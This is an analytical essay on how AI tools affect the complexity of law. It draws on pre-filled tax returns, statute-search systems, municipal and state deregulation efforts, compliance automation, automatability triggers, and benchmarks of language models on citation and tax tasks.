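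Lucas Goodman and three co-authors estimated in *Automatic Tax Filing* (2022) how well pre-filled tax returns would work in the United States, where tax software companies have lobbied against them. They took a large sample of returns for 2019, worked out what the IRS could have filled in from the reports it received that year and each person's previous return, and compared the results with what people had filed. The IRS could have accurately filled in between 41 and 48 percent of returns, or 62 to 73 million. The success rate was lower for people with high incomes and higher for those who were unmarried or had fewer dependents.

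By pre-filling returns, the IRS could spare nearly half of filers most of the work without any change in the law. For many of the others, it doesn't know facts such as who supports a child or what a self-employed person spent on supplies. If Congress wanted pre-filled returns for nearly everyone, it would have to base fewer provisions on facts that only the taxpayer knows. It would have little reason to simplify calculations such as phase-outs, because an agency's computer does them as easily as TurboTax does.

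Pre-filling also removes the remaining burden that taxpayers feel when they comply. Someone who accepts a finished return with one click may know even less about the law than a TurboTax user, who has to answer questions. The law would become simpler only if complaints from inside the tax agency restrained lawmakers more than taxpayers' complaints used to.

Countries with little or no filing do not clearly have simpler tax law. France introduced pre-filled returns in 2006, and Benzarti and Wallossek found that its tax code was among the six that had grown. Most British employees file no return, because their employers deduct the right amount of tax during the year, yet Britain's tax legislation is among the longest in the world. Sweden is a better example, since it taxes spouses separately and gives employees few deductions. But it adopted separate taxation in 1971, long before its tax agency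 sent out pre-filled returns. Simple rules probably did more to make pre-filling possible there than pre-filling did to simplify the rules.

### Searching the law with language models

People have to find obsolete rules before they can repeal them. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Justice Department spent two years in the 1980s trying to count federal crimes and gave up. Stanford's RegLab, the group behind the paper, built a search system called STARA that splits a legal code into separate provisions and attaches the definitions, headings and cross-references needed to understand each one. A language model then checks whether each provision matches the search, for example whether it requires somebody to write a report.

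Reading everything makes a large difference. In one test in *What Is the Law?*, STARA found 99.8 percent of the relevant provisions, and 98 percent of its results were correct. Google's general research tool found 14 percent of the provisions, and OpenAI's found 4 percent. Westlaw's commercial legal tool returned 121 provisions that did not exist, more than half of its results, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

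Comparing laws across states is harder. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) tested five language models on state unemployment insurance law, checking them against answers that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling. The best model was right 68 percent of the time. In one case Gemini correctly read a Colorado threshold as 20 days but gave the federal one, which has nearly the same wording, as 20 weeks. Most of the models were small, and today's are far better, so error rates should have fallen.

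*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA and two commercial tools on 1,647 of these questions. STARA agreed with the government's lawyers 83 percent of the time, Lexis+ AI 64 percent and Westlaw AI 58 percent. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50 percent. The researchers then checked many of STARA's apparent errors and found that the lawyers had missed some provisions, including self-employment programs in five states. Correcting for these omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. The researchers, who included some of STARA's developers, did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, whose scores might also have risen. Even so, the test shows that software can find provisions that lawyers miss.

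An accuracy of 92 percent is good enough for a list that lawyers will check, but too low for deleting law automatically, since it would mean about 130 wrong answers in this test alone.

### San Francisco's 362-page clean-up

San Francisco's municipal codes and resolutions contain about 16 million words. Working with the city attorney, Surani and colleagues used STARA to find every report that the law required city departments to produce. They found 528, more than twice as many as in 2000, although the city's workforce had grown by only 10 percent. One was a report due every two years on sidewalk newspaper racks, all of which the city has since removed.

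City Attorney David Chiu said that without STARA the city would probably never have undertaken the project. This is the best evidence that language models can lead to simplification, because the cost of searching had been an obstacle. In a related search that took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents, STARA found the 111 city commissions already on record and 33 more. Apolitical reported an estimate of $3,000 for doing that search by hand.

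But checking the results, consulting departments and writing the proposal took about as long as they would have without AI. By June 2025 the city had a draft that would delete or merge 36 percent of the reports it could change. A year later the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, was still debating the ordinance, which had grown to 362 pages. It would remove around 150 sections and change a few dozen others. Mission Local (2026) reported that the board's clerk and a member of her staff had trouble working out what some of the changes were, and the official summary did not mention every change. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she had run the ordinance through Claude, Anthropic's language model, to understand it.

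Melgar supported most of the cuts but asked if the city still needed to track whether women were paid the same as men. The board postponed the vote by two weeks. Amendments restored reports on sexual harassment, domestic violence data and help for small businesses, and the ordinance then passed 7 to 4, Mission Local (2026) reported. Opponents disliked, among other changes, that the city would audit its use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year.

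Nobody needed to defend the requirement about newspaper racks, but the surveillance audit, though a chore for the departments, told the public what they were doing. STARA can find both requirements equally well, but only people can decide whether an audit is worth the trouble. The city also put all its changes into one ordinance, which made the proposal too complicated for some of the people voting on it. One opponent suggested several smaller bills, which would have let the board pass the easy cuts first.

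### Ohio and Virginia

Ohio has claimed a much larger success. Hariri and Ho report that the state, using an AI tool from the consulting firm Deloitte, "purported to eliminate" 5 million words, or a third of its code. Cauble's work on tax law shows that the number of words cut is a poor measure of how many duties were removed. If Ohio mostly deleted duplicates, its code is easier to search, but businesses there must still do nearly everything they did before.

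Virginia counted requirements instead of words. Governor Glenn Youngkin took office in 2022 and ordered agencies to cut requirements by 25 percent. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) puts the final reduction at 35.7 percent and the savings at $1.4 billion a year. Two agencies account for more than three-quarters of the reduction.

| Agency | Requirements at the start | Requirements at the end | Reduction |
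|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and Community Development | 161,262 | 113,025 | 48,237 |
| Transportation | 73,618 | 29,845 | 43,773 |
| All others | 100,631 | 72,857 | 27,774 |
| Total | 335,511 | 215,727 | 119,784 |

The housing department judged 98.5 percent of its requirements critical to health, safety and welfare, so it could not delete them. Instead it calculated that changes to the building code had cut the cost of a typical new house by $24,102. That was 25.7 percent of the estimated $93,870 that regulation adds to the cost of a home, and the department received credit for cutting its requirements by a similar share. Cheaper houses are a benefit, but builders still have to follow most of the code.

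The transportation department stopped requiring permit holders to follow thousands of pages of outside documents and put the relevant parts in each permit. Bull and McLaughlin (2026) say in *The Virginia Model* that people must still comply with "most of the same requirements," but argue that a tailored permit is much easier to follow. They are surely right, so the change made the rules simpler for permit holders even if it hardly reduced the number of duties.

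AI had little to do with most of this. Agencies began using it for their reviews only in the second half of 2025. Before the AI pilot started, Bull and McLaughlin expected a reduction of about 33 percent by the end of the governor's term, less than three percentage points below the final figure. The pilot's software scanned the state's guidance documents and suggested shortening most of them by 10 to 50 percent, but many agencies said they had no time to make the changes. The state cut the length of its guidance by 50 percent, almost entirely by deleting whole documents.

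The people describing Virginia's results also have an interest in them. Bull directed the office that ran the program. McLaughlin, who is also an author of the CRA paper, wrote an article promoting AI in government, *The AI bull case for the republic* (Jones and McLaughlin, 2025), with the chief executive of the company that conducted the pilot. Bull and McLaughlin are nonetheless candid in their essay on Virginia about how the state counted.

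### The federal deregulation tool

The most ambitious plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which President Trump created in 2025 to cut the federal government. Its AI tool would examine about 200,000 federal regulations, and a presentation projected that 100,000 could be eliminated by January 2026, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks.

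Staff received the results in a spreadsheet with one row for each section. Under the *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) reviewer guide, they were to concentrate on deletions and explain any changes in the yellow cells. A language model would then include their explanations in the draft rules. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the documents presented elimination as "the default case," so reviewers who wanted to keep a section had to object.

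Defaults matter when reviewers are short of time and the tool makes mistakes. According to The Daily Beast, one employee said the tool had wrongly judged in a couple of places that a regulation went beyond its statute. Such an error could lead an agency to repeal a rule that Congress had required it to write. The department said it did not intend the tool to replace its staff's judgment.

More than 99 percent of federal restrictions were still in place when the deadline passed. McLaughlin and Rozinsky counted 162 repeals, which cannot be compared directly with the target of 100,000 because one rule can repeal many sections. But their count includes repeals of every kind, and the tool could have been responsible for only some of them.

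According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the Treasury accounted for 61 percent of the savings the administration claimed, although none of its 118 actions was a rulemaking. Most were IRS notices and declarations that old rulings were obsolete. A language model is well suited to finding such material, and removing it is easy because hardly anyone's duties change.

### Why old rules survive

*Code Rot*, by Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, argues that obsolete law is a predictable result of how legislatures work. Politicians facing an election gain more from passing a new law than from maintaining an old one, and no institution has the job of removing obsolete laws. CRA points out that regulators also tend to keep their rules, because an agency gets more blame for allowing something that later causes harm than for blocking something useful. A better search tool doesn't change these incentives.

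Some governments have changed the incentives instead. According to Bull and McLaughlin, British Columbia cut its regulations by about 40 percent within three years of starting in 2001, long before language models could help. It kept a public count of requirements, so everyone could see whether the total was rising. Idaho more than halved its restrictions and now makes agencies justify each regulation every five years or lose it. These cases show that a determined government can reverse the buildup of rules even when firms and taxpayers have plenty of software.

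RegLab's later work combines AI search with a change of this kind. Its researchers scanned 500 million words of statutes from all 50 states and found that California's reporting requirements grew by 400 percent between 2000 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) reports that about 30 percent of the state's ongoing reports may never have been completed. In Maryland, reading the required reports could take up to 14 weeks, a week longer than the legislative session. RegLab now offers states a model law under which reporting requirements expire automatically. Supporters of a report would then have to persuade the legislature to renew it, whereas today its opponents must win a vote to end it.

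New York's governor ordered a similar clean-up in July 2026, using RegLab's data. State law still requires education officials to report on action against "subversive" teachers, under a measure the Supreme Court found unconstitutional in 1967. That requirement should be easy to repeal, but whether the state can cut a report that somebody still reads will depend on who reads it and how much influence they have.

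Governments can also use the same technology to make an unnecessary rule easier to obey. CRA warns that careless automation "may entrench inefficiencies," and says reformers should first ask whether the rule itself needs changing. One of its examples of automation that works is Symbium, a company that has coded parts of California's permit rules so that homeowners can get automatic approval for solar panels. Automatic approval is a clear gain if the permit prevents fires or dangerous wiring. But if some of the permit's requirements serve no purpose, a homeowner approved within minutes has little reason to complain about them.

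## What language models change

Symbium could approve solar panels automatically only because its staff had first turned the permit rules into code. That kind of work is expensive. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IRS needed $16 million and more than two years to build Direct File, its free filing program. OpenTaxSolver, a free, open-source program, has more than 16,000 lines of code.

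The expense of coding rules limited which ones software could take over. No company would code a sign ordinance that binds 200 shops. Programs also left vague questions, such as which expenses are "ordinary and necessary," to the user. So when lawmakers wrote obscure or vague rules, people still noticed the work those rules caused.

A language model can attempt those questions. Suppose a florist gives flowers to a hospital for publicity and wants to deduct the cost. A model can take the statute, some court decisions and the florist's description, and draft an opinion on whether the expense qualifies. The law is as uncertain as before, and a judge might disagree, but the florist has an answer in seconds and may stop worrying. Older software handled arithmetic and cross-references for people, and language models can also handle interpretation, or at least make people feel that it is done.

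### What counts as machine readable

A German copyright case shows how this could change people's legal duties. LAION, a nonprofit, published links to billions of online images, and developers used the links to train image generators. German law lets people copy works for text and data mining, which means analyzing them by computer. Copyright owners can opt out of mining that isn't for scientific research, but only in a "machine readable" way. Many experts took "machine readable" to mean robots.txt, a standard file that lists which parts of a website scraping programs may visit. The photographer Robert Kneschke relied instead on a website's terms of service, which used ordinary language to prohibit scraping.

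According to Ohm, the trial court in Hamburg reasoned that "machine readable" covers anything that "state-of-the-art technologies" can read. A language model built into a scraper could find the terms, pick out the relevant passage and interpret it. The court also thought it inconsistent to let developers build ever better text-reading models under the mining exception without expecting them to use such models to read an opt-out.

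LAION won under the exception for scientific research, so the point did not decide the case. An appeal court upheld that result in December 2025. It was not persuaded that software could have interpreted such terms in 2021, when LAION gathered its data. But today's models can interpret them easily.

Under the trial court's reasoning, any published law becomes machine-readable once models can read it well enough, even if no official codes it. Coding exposed flaws like the useless $30,000 limit in the heating grant, and a ministry that relies on models to read its rules loses that pressure to simplify them. The same reasoning also lets the law impose duties that people could not perform by hand. No team could read the terms of service behind billions of images, so a scraper can respect them all only by using a model.

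### Compliance costs close to zero

Ohm uses the Hamburg ruling as part of his evidence that AI will push the cost of compliance close to zero. He also argues that most compliance work is simpler than other legal work, so AI should automate it sooner. His main example is the EU AI Act, which is as long as a typical novel. He thinks teams of lawyers would need weeks to organize its requirements, while a model can summarize it in seconds. Most of the Act's duties involve producing technical documentation, risk assessments, dataset summaries and staff training, and he argues that current models can do each of these partly or entirely.

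His forecast covers paperwork in a broad sense, including paperwork that takes judgment, but not the changes in behavior that a law demands. If a city bans facial recognition, its police must dismantle their systems and find other ways to investigate, and AI does not remove that burden. He also expects some paperwork to stay expensive. A rule that requires a company's board to review a decision, or the company to consult the public, needs people by definition. Ambiguous rules will be hard to automate, and AI agents take money and energy to run.

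Within those limits, Ohm thinks people should stop treating the compliance burden as an objection to new rules, though they could still object that a rule is useless or badly aimed. Earlier writers feared that lawmakers would stop worrying about the burden, but Ohm, who wants stronger regulation of AI, recommends that they stop. He also warns that this could lead to laws "beyond human comprehension" and to "warrens of arbitrage, fraud, and unfair competition," as companies answer complicated rules with equally complicated responses. His remedy is for lawmakers to choose to keep rules simple enough for people to understand, even without the complaints that used to push them to do so.

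Firms would still have some complaints about regulation, since paperwork is only part of what they dislike. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites an estimate that regulatory tasks account for 1.34 percent of an average firm's labor costs.

### Work that stays expensive

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, agree that AI will do much compliance work, but they expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does. An AI agent that works on a computer cannot guard a data center. Some safety tests need people to try to provoke a model into misbehaving. And if a law makes developers wait six months before releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their most advanced models, software cannot shorten the wait.

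They also point out that software arriving in three years does not help a firm comply today. If a legislature regulates early, firms bear the full cost of compliance, but if it waits for better software, it may act too late. They propose an automatability trigger, a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable cost.

### An automatability trigger at work

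Their sample bill would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain dangerous AI models without authorization. It covers a model if training took more than $10 million of computing and if the model would help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. The help must raise that person's chance of success by 50 percent, or cut the cost by 50 percent, compared with having only the internet. Testing for this now relies heavily on human experts, whom a small company might be unable to afford. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test met these conditions:

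- It can determine whether the bill covers a model.
- It wrongly flags at most 1 percent of the models that the bill does not cover, and misses at most 1 percent of those it does.
- Every affected firm can use it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces an easily interpretable summary for people to review.

All the figures are placeholders for a legislature to change. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and the test only just meets the conditions. It would miss a dangerous model about once in ten years. It would also flag about ten harmless models a year, so about half of its alarms would be false and the human review would matter a great deal. Developers would pay up to $10 million a year in total.

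The Secretary would struggle to establish the error rates. Even if a test correctly identified all of 300 dangerous models, that would barely be enough to show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that it misses fewer than 1 percent. Probably no one has 300 such models, and experts would have to assess each one by hand. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that triggers will be hard to design and could bring a rule into force too late if the dangerous models arrive before the test does. They add that a malicious developer could use the test to train a model to engineer pathogens.

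The clause would allow complexity in one respect, because it caps the price of a test but not the length of the law, the number of exceptions or the number of other laws with their own triggers. A legislature could replace the two pathogen criteria with 200, and the bill would still take effect if a $10,000 test could apply them. The summary for human reviewers explains the result for one model and need not make the law any easier to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier also see an advantage in letting legislators amend such a law without making firms rebuild their compliance systems. Easier amendments are useful in a fast-moving field, but they also make a rebound more likely.

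The clause would also restrain lawmakers, because a rule that no test can apply accurately would never take effect. Someone can measure a test's accuracy only if they know the right answers, so people must be able to apply the rule in at least some cases. A legislature could strengthen this restraint by, for example, letting the bill take effect only if several experts, reading it without software, agreed on which models in a sample it covered.

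They also suggest that firms that properly use an approved compliance tool might be presumed to have obeyed the law. Firms would then have good reason to do whatever the tool accepted and little reason to read the statute.

### AI for the people who write rules

Drafting also takes work, and a shortage of people to do it has limited how much detail lawmakers can put into a bill. In a January 2025 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier predicted that AI would ease this shortage, and compared giving an office one AI tool to adding several people to its staff. A model can draft a passage on crop machinery as readily as one on street lighting, and it can keep track of thousands of pages at once. Legislators could then cover more topics and "fill in more baroque detail" on each.

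Sanders and Schneier think legislators will want the extra detail. Lobbyists already supply paragraphs and exceptions free of charge. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, which had given federal agencies broad power to fill gaps in statutes, so Congress now has to settle more details itself. But Sanders and Schneier also expect AI to make some laws clearer. For example, a model can detect that a long insurance bill lists the same disasters every time except once. Such slips can matter enormously, and in 2015 a four-word mistake nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act.

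Some lawmakers already use language models. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue describes how Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative without paid staff, uses them to summarize bills, suggest revisions and compare other states' laws. One of these comparisons led her to introduce a privacy bill based on California's. McQue also reports that the Trump administration plans to draft transportation regulations with Google's Gemini and that the Education Department is experimenting with AI drafting. The article names the department as a client of Vulcan Technologies, a company that sells AI tools for reviewing regulations, but a comment signed by Vulcan's chief executive denies this.

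Priestley uses AI much as she would use a good research assistant, and she has another person check the results. She worries more about lobbyists, who could hand a committee chair AI-written text that no lawyer has reviewed. In 2023, legislators in a Brazilian city voted for a law without knowing ChatGPT had written it. None of these examples shows that AI has made laws more complex. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects models trained on existing laws to push drafters towards conformity.

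Faster drafting is also unlikely to produce many more statutes. Members of Congress already introduce far more bills than they pass, because most bills lack majority support. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu had ChatGPT write a resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI, but the resolution still needed votes to pass. Debate also slowed San Francisco's clean-up, even though the search was fast.

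Bargaining can make complexity worse, however. A senator may offer a vote in return for an exception, which somebody has to write so that it fits the rest of the bill. If a model can do that overnight, party leaders can strike more such deals. Sanders and Schneier observe that gridlock makes each major bill look like a once-in-a-generation opportunity, so everyone tries to get something into it. Faster drafting would then make laws longer rather than more numerous.

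Unlike legislatures, agencies can issue regulations without assembling a majority, and they issue thousands a year. Faster drafting could therefore raise their output more directly. They must still consider public comments on each proposal, and Calo fears that AI-written comments will flood that process. Agencies can also use AI to find rules to repeal.

### How well models follow rules

Language models can take over compliance only if they apply rules correctly. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl 2025) tested them on the Bluebook, a manual that spends more than 500 pages on how to cite legal sources. For example, when "e.g." follows certain words, the comma before it must be in italics but the comma after it must not. In the May 2025 version of the study, five leading models produced fully correct citations 69 to 74 percent of the time. Giving one of them the rules raised its score only to 77 percent.

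The current version, from 2026, uses harder tasks, including footnotes from a real law review, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Six newer models working alone scored between 22.7 and 51.3 percent. Dahl mostly ran them without the extended reasoning that helps models with mathematics, but for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, turning it on raised the score only from 42.2 to 47.5 percent. Supplying the relevant rules raised that model's score to 63.1 percent.

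Scores were higher when the models only sorted the facts into labeled fields, such as court, volume and page, and an ordinary program then applied the coded rules. Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5 percent with this method. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model, rose from 22.7 to 77 percent, well above the best score any model achieved alone. The models understood the sources fairly well, but they were bad at applying hundreds of fussy rules exactly.

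Results on tax returns follow the same pattern. In July 2025, the best model tested in *TaxCalcBench* got fewer than a third of 51 fairly simple federal returns right, even with all the facts supplied. Models used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility. Han and colleagues found that by October 2026, GPT-6 could complete 66 percent of returns without errors if it could search the web, and 100 percent if it first wrote a program to do the calculations.

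A model wrote the program by turning each box on a tax form into a small function, following the IRS's instructions for that box. The researchers ran the program on sample returns with known answers, and the model rewrote the functions that gave wrong results. They then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had written for TaxCalcBench and that had not been used in the repairs. The table shows the share of 2025 returns that were entirely correct. The last column gives the result for the better of two repair methods.

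| Model | Answering directly, with web search | Program written in one pass | Program after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

Long calculations explain much of the difference. Some boxes depend on a chain of up to 30 earlier results, and Han and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in the longer chains. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets a 30-step chain right only 74 percent of the time, while a correct program makes no mistakes in a chain of any length.

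Computational complexity therefore still hinders a model that works directly from the text, but it is much less of an obstacle for a model that writes a program. One function from the study calculates the 2025 cap on deducting state and local taxes. For most filers the cap is $40,000, minus 30 percent of income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000. The function is only a few lines long, and Congress could make the formula much longer without filers noticing. If models can write such programs cheaply, companies will also be able to write one for the sign ordinance that binds 200 shops.

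Real taxpayers also forget to mention things. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, gives a model some of the facts and makes it ask a simulated taxpayer for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score for getting every key field right, at 64 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the final outcome, which it got right in 81.8 percent of cases.

Corporate tax research is harder still. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, has 193 questions of the kind a company's tax department handles, and a language model grades the answers against experts' checklists. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 77.6 percent when partly correct answers earned credit, but it met every item on the checklist for only 49.2 percent of questions. Models did best at calculations and worst at producing filings and working out which rulings applied. Each of the leading model's answers took 29 minutes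 and cost about $13, much less than a tax lawyer would charge. These results support Ohm's prediction about cost more than his confidence that models can already do the work alone.

### Errors that nobody can check

People also make mistakes on tax returns, but someone who can follow the rules has a chance of noticing a wrong result. In at least a sixth of the cases in the DAPLab test, Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right but at least one key field wrong. A taxpayer who looked only at the refund would have missed the error, which can cause trouble in an audit or on a later return.

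Asking a second model to check the first may not help, since models can make the same mistake. Vals AI published the results for one question, about tax credits that New York and California give to partners in a business. Eleven of the 18 models failed on how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business, so one model would often have confirmed another's error. The leading models also wrote answers about four times as long as the experts' reference answers, which gives a human checker more to read.

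Han and colleagues used a better check, comparing 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the matching parts of a trusted reference program. Another AI tool proved that 43 pairs always gave the same result and found inputs for which the other seven differed. The model's function was wrong in six of those. In the seventh, the error was in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit when the IRS's instructions specified $200,000.

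The researchers could settle that disagreement because they could read the instructions. If the law had been too complicated for anyone to follow, they would have known only that two programs disagreed. Every accuracy score for these models likewise depends on accountants or lawyers having first worked out the right answers. The tests were also incomplete, since the 51 returns used about 73 percent of the branches in the reference tax software. A program could pass them all and still get an unusual family's taxes wrong. Nobody could measure a model's accuracy on law that no person can apply, and that would be a problem even if citizens were not entitled to law they can understand.

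Shared errors are more serious at scale. If software misreads a provision that applies to ten million people, all of them may get the wrong result, whereas people working by hand would make many different mistakes. But a shared error is easy to correct everywhere once someone finds it, especially if it is in program code that an expert can inspect.

### Duties that only machines can perform

People cannot check compliance with some rules by hand, even when the rules are simple. Bill Marino and Nicholas Lane argue this about AI regulation in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*. An AI system may contain dozens of models from outside suppliers, train on an enormous amount of data and change every day. Human assessors' findings may be out of date by the time they finish examining it.

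Marino and Lane propose two programs. An "Inspector" continuously checks the AI system against the law. If it finds, for example, that a dataset has more errors than the EU AI Act allows, it sends the dataset and the relevant provision to a "Mechanic," which cleans the data. The Inspector then checks again. Marino and Lane want the repaired system to go back into use without a person's approval, because waiting for it would lose much of the speed. If the two programs get stuck repeating these steps, the overall system could pause the AI. A regulator could run the Inspector while the developer ran the Mechanic, which would provide an outside check.

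The machine in this example is necessary because of the amount of data. The Act's requirement itself, that training data be reasonably free of errors, is easy to understand, and people could check the Inspector's work by examining a sample of records. But someone has to decide how many errors are reasonable, and if the Inspector's designers choose 2 percent, that becomes the rule in practice. Marino and Lane acknowledge that compliance may not always have a yes-or-no answer, and that parts of the Act depend on unsolved technical problems. Their argument shows that firms will need machines to apply some rules, but it is not a reason to write rules that only machines can understand.

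### Consulting the law before each act

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that AI agents apply the law every time they act. Governments would register each agent and tie it to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. A digital legal document attached to the agent would set out its authority and could include a "legal context clause," which brings in the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply to each act, as they stand when the agent acts.

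Suppose a paint company's agent orders a solvent on the day a new restriction on it takes effect at noon. The system would allow the order at 11:59 and could block it at 12:01, even if nobody at the company had heard of the restriction. Blycha and colleagues mainly want to settle who is liable when an agent causes harm and who owns what it produces. They argue that courts work too slowly and too long after the event to govern agents that act at machine speed.

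The system would still have to interpret the law correctly. Dahl argues that if models cannot reliably follow citation rules, we should not be confident that they can follow the law in general. A coded rule engine could help with a numerical limit on solvents, but many court decisions depend on what was reasonable in the circumstances, which is much harder to code.

If the system did work, it would remove another practical limit on lawmakers. Legislatures often delay new rules for months so that people can learn about them and adjust. Agents wouldn't need that notice, so a government could change the solvent rule every day. But the company's chemists would still need to know which solvent they could count on using next week.

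## What people must understand to oversee rules

The paint company's chemists do not have to read the law on solvents if they can find out what it allows. Somebody, perhaps a lawyer at a trade association, has to notice if the company's agent mistakenly blocks an order that the law allows. Before legislators amend the law, they need some idea of which factories the change would hurt. Oversight includes all of this work, so anyone who claims that complex rules prevent oversight has to specify who can no longer do which part.

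### Three abilities and who needs them

To oversee rules, people must be able to tell what the rules require in a particular case, notice an error without relying on the tool that made it, and foresee what an amendment would do.

People can sometimes notice an error without repeating the calculation. A shopper whose bill for bread and milk comes to $400 knows that the till is wrong without seeing its program. An agency can have its staff work through a random sample of cases by hand, compare its software's results with those of a program that other people wrote, or look into a sudden rise in complaints. Each method depends on some knowledge that did not come from the original software.

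The effects of an amendment are harder to foresee because rules depend on one another. For example, raising the income limit for the heating grant could also add children to the school meals program tied to it, even though the amendment doesn't mention schools.

| | Telling what the rules require | Noticing an error | Foreseeing an amendment's effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People bound by the rules | In their own case, before they act | Well enough to question a result | Only roughly, as voters |
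| Specialists | In any case in their field | By recalculating it independently | In detail |
| Lawmakers | In typical cases | By getting independent advice | The main effects, before they vote |

By this standard, oversight can still work even if most citizens never read the law. It fails if people cannot contest their own results, if specialists cannot check the software, or if lawmakers cannot find out what they are voting on.

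### Why law should be intelligible

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. One is writing rules that nobody can understand. Others include keeping the rules secret, changing them so often that people cannot plan around them, and demanding the impossible. Fuller thought a system that failed completely in any of these ways would not be a legal system at all, because law is supposed to guide people's conduct and people cannot follow rules they cannot understand.

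Fuller accepted that many people obey the law by copying others who know it better, rather than by studying the statutes themselves. He wanted law to be public partly so that those who did read it could criticize it. His requirement that laws be clear therefore allows people to rely on specialists. The requirement is harder to apply to a tax code in which each line is precise but the combined effect is hard to understand.

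Zelenak objected to the alternative minimum tax and phase-outs mainly because of this problem, writing that "taxation without comprehension is as inimical to democracy as taxation without representation." Software can do the arithmetic, but taxpayers then see what they owe without seeing how the rules produced it, so they cannot judge whether the rules are fair to them or to anyone else.

Working out the tax by hand would not have told people much about its fairness either. Some of Zelenak's best evidence against the minimum tax is that people earning a few hundred thousand dollars were more likely to owe it than people earning over $1 million. Nobody could have learned that from filling in the form. To judge whether a tax is fair to other people, voters need figures on who pays it, which a government can publish however complicated the rules are. They also need specialists who understand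 the rules to explain why the tax falls where it does.

The economist Austan Goolsbee had raised a more practical objection in *The TurboTax Revolution* (2004). Congress complicates the tax code to influence behavior, but people don't respond to incentives they don't understand. Zelenak gives the example of parents who count on a tax credit when they choose a private college, then discover too late that their income is too high to get it. Some people who bought hybrid cars before 2009 lost a widely advertised credit because they owed the minimum tax. Others may have ignored the credit because they wrongly feared they would owe that tax.

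The unclaimed business refunds that Mahon and Zwick studied are consistent with Goolsbee's point. That point also gives lawmakers a reason for restraint even when nobody complains, since an incentive that nobody understands takes effort to pass and achieves little. However, a politician who mainly wants credit for passing a tax break may not care how many people respond to it.

### Nobody ever understood the whole code

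Defenders of complex law can reply that software did not take away any understanding the public used to have. Reading the 4.3 million words of the Internal Revenue Code once, at 250 words a minute, would take about seven working weeks, not counting the regulations. Specialists have always divided the law among themselves, and lawmakers have always asked them for help. *The Easy Case Against Tax Simplification* argues that complexity is inevitable and worth accepting for a fairer and more efficient tax.

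Language models make this reply stronger, because anyone can now ask one what a bill would do, as Supervisor Melgar did with San Francisco's 362-page ordinance. Most citizens have never had this much help with a bill before.

People can also get a good explanation before they act. Walker (2022), in *Tax Complexity and Technology*, accepts that tax preparation software is a black box, but argues that planning software can restore "functional transparency" by showing people how a decision would affect their taxes. The parents choosing a college could learn in time that they would not get the credit. Such tools largely answer Goolsbee's objection if people use them.

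Walker adds that transparency has a drawback. People who don't notice that a phase-out has raised the tax on their next dollar have no reason to work less because of it, so opacity can make an income tax less harmful to the economy. He therefore wants the government to provide or subsidize planning software for people with lower incomes. This would help them claim more of the benefits meant for them without helping richer people plan around their taxes.

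The civic side of the argument is less settled. In his 2013 book *Learning to Love Form 1040*, Zelenak argued that filing a return makes people conscious of their share in paying for government, and feared that they would lose trust if they only keyed numbers into a computer. Jay Soled, a tax professor at Rutgers, predicted the opposite in a review of the book: taxpayers would respect a government that made filing efficient, and would take pride in preparing their own returns. Neither man gives much evidence for his prediction. Even if Soled is right, people can respect an efficient system that overcharges them.

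### An adviser that is always right

Suppose a country gives everyone an adviser that can always explain their tax bill or benefits correctly and in plain words. The underlying law is 50 million words long, and nobody understands more than a small part of it.

The country checks parents' income every week for a childcare subsidy and once a year for a tax credit. A nurse with irregular shifts asks about her payments and learns that she earned too much for the subsidy in 11 weeks of the year. An office worker with the same annual income learns that he qualified every week. Both explanations are true, but neither reveals that, across the country, parents with irregular hours receive an average of $900 a year less than parents who earn the same amount in steady wages. No legislator intended this difference, and it could continue for decades without anyone noticing.

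The system is not completely opaque, since the adviser could find the gap in seconds if someone thought to ask it to compare the two groups. But a request for every case in which people with the same income receive different amounts would return millions of results. Most of these differences would be intentional, because parliament means to treat parents and pensioners differently. Finding the mistakes among them takes people who know what the rules are for and have time to look.

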